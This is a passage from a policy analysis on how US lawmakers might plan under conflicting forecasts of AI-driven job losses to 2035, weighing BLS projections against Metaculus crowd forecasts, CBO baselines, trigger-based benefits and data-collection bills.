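| 12 | 40 | 30% | Not worth having | Not worth having |

The disagreement matters only for programs whose threshold lies between 4% and 25%. For the milder outcome of any fall in employment, the same two distributions give probabilities of about 34% and 58%. So even someone who relies only on the BLS projection, allowing for its past errors, should see a one-in-three chance that employment will be lower in 2035 than in 2025.

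The 4% is probably too low because it is based on errors from two decades in which no technology could do a large share of office work.

### Decisions that can wait

Waiting has a value if the evidence will improve. Call the program's cost C and the extra damage from starting late D. If waiting would reveal for certain whether the losses were coming, acting now is better only when

probability > C / (C + D)

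With a cost of 5 and delay damage of 10, the threshold is 33%, so even someone who accepts the Metaculus probability should wait. If delay damage is 30, the threshold falls to 14%, and the same person should act now.

Congress can respond late with unemployment benefits and reverse the decision fairly easily, as it has done in past recessions by extending them and letting the extensions lapse afterwards. Education policy is harder to delay or reverse. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031 and may work into the 2070s. Colleges also need years to hire teachers and design courses.

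Some damage from delay is hard to see as it happens. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a Senate hearing in July at which Justin Heck of the advocacy group Opportunity@Work warned that a company that automates the demanding parts of junior jobs can lose the people who would have become its managers. The company would notice the shortage only years later.

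*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives two more reasons not to wait. The first is that it takes time to collect data and then reach political agreement. In the "China shock", when Chinese imports displaced many American factory workers, much of the policy debate came after the damage had become entrenched. The second is that if most of the gains from AI go to the owners of capital, they may become powerful enough to block policies that others want.

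A long lead time doesn't justify relying on one forecast, though. BLS expects 10% more software developers by 2035, and Metaculus expects 10% fewer. A college that closed its computing department because of the Metaculus forecast could regret it for a decade. Shorter courses, and degrees that combine computing with another subject, would be easier to defend under either forecast.

### Decisions that need one number

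Under its present rules, Congress needs a single baseline to score a tax bill, rather than a probability distribution, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster than CBO projects, federal debt in 30 years would be about 136% of GDP instead of 175%.

Much of that improvement may never happen. About 30 of the 39 points arise because spending other than interest grows more slowly than GDP. For example, retirees' benefits, and part of the defense budget for the first ten years, rise with prices rather than wages. But for decades Congress has kept revenue, and most spending outside the largest benefit programs, roughly stable as a share of GDP. If it continues to do so, most of the improvement will disappear.

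Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does, but that he doesn't think anybody can know the real number. Overestimating growth is more harmful than underestimating it, because Congress may spend money that never arrives, whereas an underestimate leaves it with more money than it expected.

The economy could also grow faster without tax revenue keeping up. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND, reports that taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of federal revenue. The Metaculus median implies employment about 3.5% below the BLS path on average from 2027 to 2036. If the missing jobs paid average wages, the federal government would lose more than $1 trillion over those ten years, even at 2026 revenue levels. Taxes on higher profits would recover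 some of that loss.

### Published scenarios

An agency that has to keep one central forecast can still publish alternative scenarios beside it. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended this to the Bank of England in April 2024, in a review the Bank had requested after failing to foresee the inflation of 2021 and 2022. He also recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, which showed uncertainty as widening bands. Later that year the Bank described three cases for how long high inflation might persist.

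CBO also publishes scenarios, but they cover a narrow range. The four in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) add between $166 billion and $379 billion, or at most 1.6%, to a projected ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. All four make the deficit larger, so none represents an AI boom that improves the budget, and the increases are too small to represent mass unemployment. Quartz noted that CBO's economic report contains no sign of the wipeout of white-collar jobs that many have predicted.

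CBO's long-term projections cover a wider range. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) cited eight alternative projections that CBO published that year. In one, productivity grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster and debt reaches 113% of GDP in 2055 instead of 156%. The newspaper attributed the faster growth to AI, but the calculation would be the same for any other cause, and it leaves out job losses.

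Dynan and colleagues add them. Their four scenarios start from CBO's projections for the next 30 years.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who gets the additional income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth |
| Lost jobs and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth |
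| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

The Metaculus median implies 5.5% fewer jobs in 2035 than BLS projects. That gap is nearly as large as the loss in the most disruptive of these scenarios, which three experienced budget economists treat as an extreme case. The loss in that scenario also builds up gradually over a much longer period.

Dynan and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios because they consider it exceedingly difficult. That is honest, but a reader can't apply a 12.5% threshold to a scenario that has no probability, and many readers will treat the four scenarios as equally likely. A crowd could supply rough probabilities. These might be wrong, but a policymaker who uses the scenarios has to assume some probabilities anyway, and it is better to write them down.

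### Policies with triggers

A trigger is a measurable threshold, fixed in advance, that starts a policy when crossed. Triggers are appealing because people who disagree about the future can vote for the same law. Those who expect few job losses also expect the law to cost little.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill of this kind. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, up from a maximum of 26 now. People who lost their jobs to technological change could get up to 26 more weeks while they retrained. The bill is unlikely to pass because Republicans control the Senate.

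The 8.5% trigger might never take effect in the situation that worries the bill's supporters. In Dynan and colleagues' permanent displacement scenario, the unemployment rate rises by only 2 points, because most of the people without jobs stop looking for work. Adding that to the 4.2% that CBO projects for the early 2030s gives 6.2%. Under the Metaculus median forecast, unemployment would exceed 8.5% only if more than four in five of the people without jobs kept looking. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), extended benefits start state by state, so the worst-hit states could still qualify.

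A better trigger for AI might be the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. It falls when people lose their jobs, whether they look for new work or give up, and an aging population barely affects it.

Triggers can also go off for the wrong reason. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending out payments automatically when unemployment rises half a point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment crossed that threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Representative Greg Casar, describes a tax on large AI companies that would pay for public jobs. The tax rate would increase if unemployment rose, even if the cause was an oil shock or a pandemic rather than automation.

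The cause of a job loss may not matter for benefits. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a safety net that helps people who lose a job for any reason, so no one would have to prove that AI was responsible. The cause matters more for the size of the response. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies, since unemployment insurance supports people between jobs and can't replace jobs that have gone for good.

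### Plans that work tolerably under both forecasts

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts run a plan through thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, and then revise it to be less vulnerable to them. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts when nobody knows how likely climate change will make them.

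The economist Charles Manski accuses official forecasters, including CBO, of "incredible certitude" when they give a single number for something they can't know that precisely, and he wants them to publish ranges. When there are no reliable probabilities, one decision rule he favors is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs.

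The table uses invented numbers to apply both ideas to the program that costs 5. A government that waits pays 5 and suffers losses of 30 before the program takes effect. A government that starts with a pilot pays 1 now. If mass job loss comes, it pays 5 to expand the pilot and loses 8 in the meantime.

| Choice | Cost if jobs hold up | Cost if jobs disappear | Expected cost at 4% | Expected cost at 25% | Largest regret |
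|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 35 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 30 |
| Pilot, then expand | 1 | 14 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Full program now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The pilot is the cheapest choice at the Metaculus probability and almost the cheapest at the probability based on BLS's errors, so a policymaker who can't choose between the two probabilities loses very little by starting with the pilot. Dynan and colleagues suggest two policies of this type: a modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers displaced by imports, and modest public purchases of company shares. They think such insurance might not cost much, but they didn't estimate the cost.

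Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it picks the full program instead, and would do so even if the chance of mass job loss were one in a thousand. That makes it a poor guide when people have some idea of the odds, as they do here.

The pilot's advantage also depends on how fast it can grow. If the government lost 20 rather than 8 while expanding it, the pilot's expected loss at a 25% probability would be 7.3, and the full program would be better. Public jobs programs can be hard to expand quickly. In the 1930s, two federal programs each employed about 3 million people, or 6% of the labor force, but Dynan and colleagues point out that construction now requires much more skill and equipment. They suggest that care for children and older people would be easier to expand.

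### Asking the crowd the agency's own question

BLS could pay for forecasts that use its own assumptions. It would ask a crowd how much the number of jobs will change by 2035 if the economy is then at full employment and there has been no war or pandemic, and how likely those conditions are. Suppose the crowd answered +2% and 55%. BLS would learn that its projection was only 1.5 points from the crowd's under the same assumptions, and that the rest of their disagreement was about whether those assumptions would hold.

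This wouldn't cost much, judging by the modest prizes on Metaculus' labor hub. An agency can also publish outside numbers without adopting them, as CBO does when it regularly compares its projections with those of private forecasters.

Conditional questions have problems of their own. If the condition isn't met, nobody gets a score, so forecasters have less reason to work hard on questions with unlikely conditions. The condition can also be evidence about the economy. Full employment in 2035 would suggest that AI had displaced fewer workers than feared, and forecasters would take that into account. Their forecasts therefore wouldn't show what would happen if the government guaranteed full employment while AI advanced quickly.

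A more practical use of crowd forecasts might be to test policies before Congress passes them. Forecasters could estimate the chance that unemployment will reach 8.5% by 2030, and how many people will have stopped looking for work if it doesn't. Those questions will resolve soon enough to score the forecasters.

### What to watch before 2030

Policymakers won't learn much from total employment by 2030 about which forecast is more accurate, because the gap between the two will still be small compared with the effect of an ordinary recession. They could learn more from narrower measures.

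Employment among young workers is the most disputed measure. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they don't claim that the damage has spread to the whole labor market.

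Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told the senators in July that the data on these young workers were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs". She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, so other economic causes may be partly responsible. Slower hiring could still be an early stage of what Metaculus forecasters expect, since an employer who wants fewer staff usually stops recruiting first.

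The Budget Lab at Yale measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole workforce. In October 2025 it found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT. Metaculus still describes the Budget Lab's research as showing no strong signals.

The Stanford and Yale findings are compatible because workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations are such a small part of the labor force that even a large change among them hardly affects the total.

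Only 15% of workers used AI daily as of May 2026, according to Metaculus, so stable employment is weak evidence for the BLS projections. Normal employment growth would be much stronger evidence if 60% of workers used AI daily.

| Measure | Latest reading | Would favor BLS | Would favor Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 19% below their peers | The gap closes, or they find work elsewhere | The gap widens and reaches older workers |
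| Mix of occupations | No discernible disruption (October 2025) | Change stays near its usual pace | Change speeds up, led by exposed occupations |
| Daily use of AI at work | 15% (May 2026) | Use spreads and exposed jobs hold up | Exposed jobs shrink as use spreads |
| Unemployment | 4.6% (CBO's projection for 2026) | Falls to about 4.4% by 2028 | Rises while output is growing |
| Productivity | No large effect from AI yet | Faster growth with steady hours and jobs | Faster growth with fewer hours and jobs |

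Unemployment is a noisy measure. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that the rate for 2026 will be between 3.9% and 5.4%, so a rise of nearly a point would not be unusual. A rise during strong GDP growth would be more informative, because it would rule out an ordinary recession.

Productivity data alone can't show which forecast is right. Faster productivity growth would raise output in the BLS method without reducing jobs, and Metaculus forecasters also expect productivity to grow faster. Economists took years to recognize past shifts in productivity growth, so even a lasting acceleration could easily go unnoticed until after 2030.

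### Better data

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, are promoting the AI Workforce PREPARE Act to improve these measurements. Roll Call reports that it would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and require the department to set up a research hub and track how workers move between affected jobs. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

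New York's legislature has gone further with its AI Labor Information Act, which would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In August the bill was waiting for the governor's signature.

Disclosure by employers is probably the weakest part of both bills. A company may blame AI for layoffs because that impresses investors more than admitting that sales are falling, or hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. One Metaculus forecaster doubts that AI directly caused most of the job losses attributed to it so far. Palagashvili's suggestions would depend less on what companies choose to report. She would link business surveys to actual hiring and wages, and add each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. She also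 wants a timely count of new one-person businesses, which official job counts could miss.

Others think Congress should help workers without waiting for better data. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) found that many of the recent bills focus on training. In the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), former BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer welcomed that bill's measures for early- and mid-career workers. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today.

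That argument is right for cheap and useful programs, such as those in the first row of the threshold table. It doesn't justify every program, because it's also uncertain whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Both sides can support improving the data, for example, because that reduces the damage from waiting.

### Should the official baseline stay the default?

The best argument for keeping the official baseline is that CBO is accountable for it, while nobody can call 61 volunteers before a committee to explain their median forecast. In 2025 CBO testified at five congressional hearings, answered 37 written questions from members and released 51 data files, along with computer code and reviews of its own accuracy.

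Metaculus is more accountable than BLS in one way, because it can't attribute a miss to a failed assumption. But if Congress relied on the crowd's ten-year forecast and it proved wrong, nobody would have to answer for the error, even if the crowd had a good record on short-term questions.

A second reason is equal treatment, because scorekeepers measure every bill against the same baseline, whoever wrote it. If the baseline moved with a live forecast, two identical bills could get different scores a week apart, and sponsors would wait for a favorable number. CBO could avoid this by freezing the crowd's forecast twice a year, as it does with its own. Better still, it could leave the score unchanged and add a second column showing how the bill would perform if employment fell. Planning for training or benefits doesn't require a single baseline.

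Manipulation is a more serious concern once a forecast affects government money. In 2012 a single trader on Intrade spent millions of dollars on contracts that paid out if Mitt Romney won the presidency, which kept Romney's price higher than on other exchanges. The standard reply to this concern is that manipulators in a busy market lose money to other traders, as this one did, and attract people who correct the price. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory by paying some traders to distort the price. The other traders allowed for the manipulators, and the price remained about as accurate as it was without them.

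Traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, but this defense is much weaker for a question about 2035, where few people would trade and those who corrected the price might not be paid for nine years. It hardly applies to a platform where forecasting is free. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, ten new accounts could set the median forecast for total employment until others updated theirs. An agency could protect itself by using a fixed panel of forecasters whose identities it had checked, and by never letting a crowd forecast trigger spending automatically.

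Government-run crowd forecasts also carry a political risk. In 2003 the Pentagon planned a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East. Ron Wyden and another senator attacked it as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon canceled it within a day. A government market that let people profit from mass unemployment might be canceled almost as quickly, though a platform without betting would be easier to defend.

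The last objection is that forecasting sites may attract people who already believe AI will transform the economy. An agency could instead recruit its own panel every year, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did. The panel could include labor economists, employers and experienced forecasters in fixed proportions, and the agency could publish each group's answers separately. The crowd's makeup would matter less if the groups agreed, and if they disagreed, policymakers would at least know whose judgement they were relying on.
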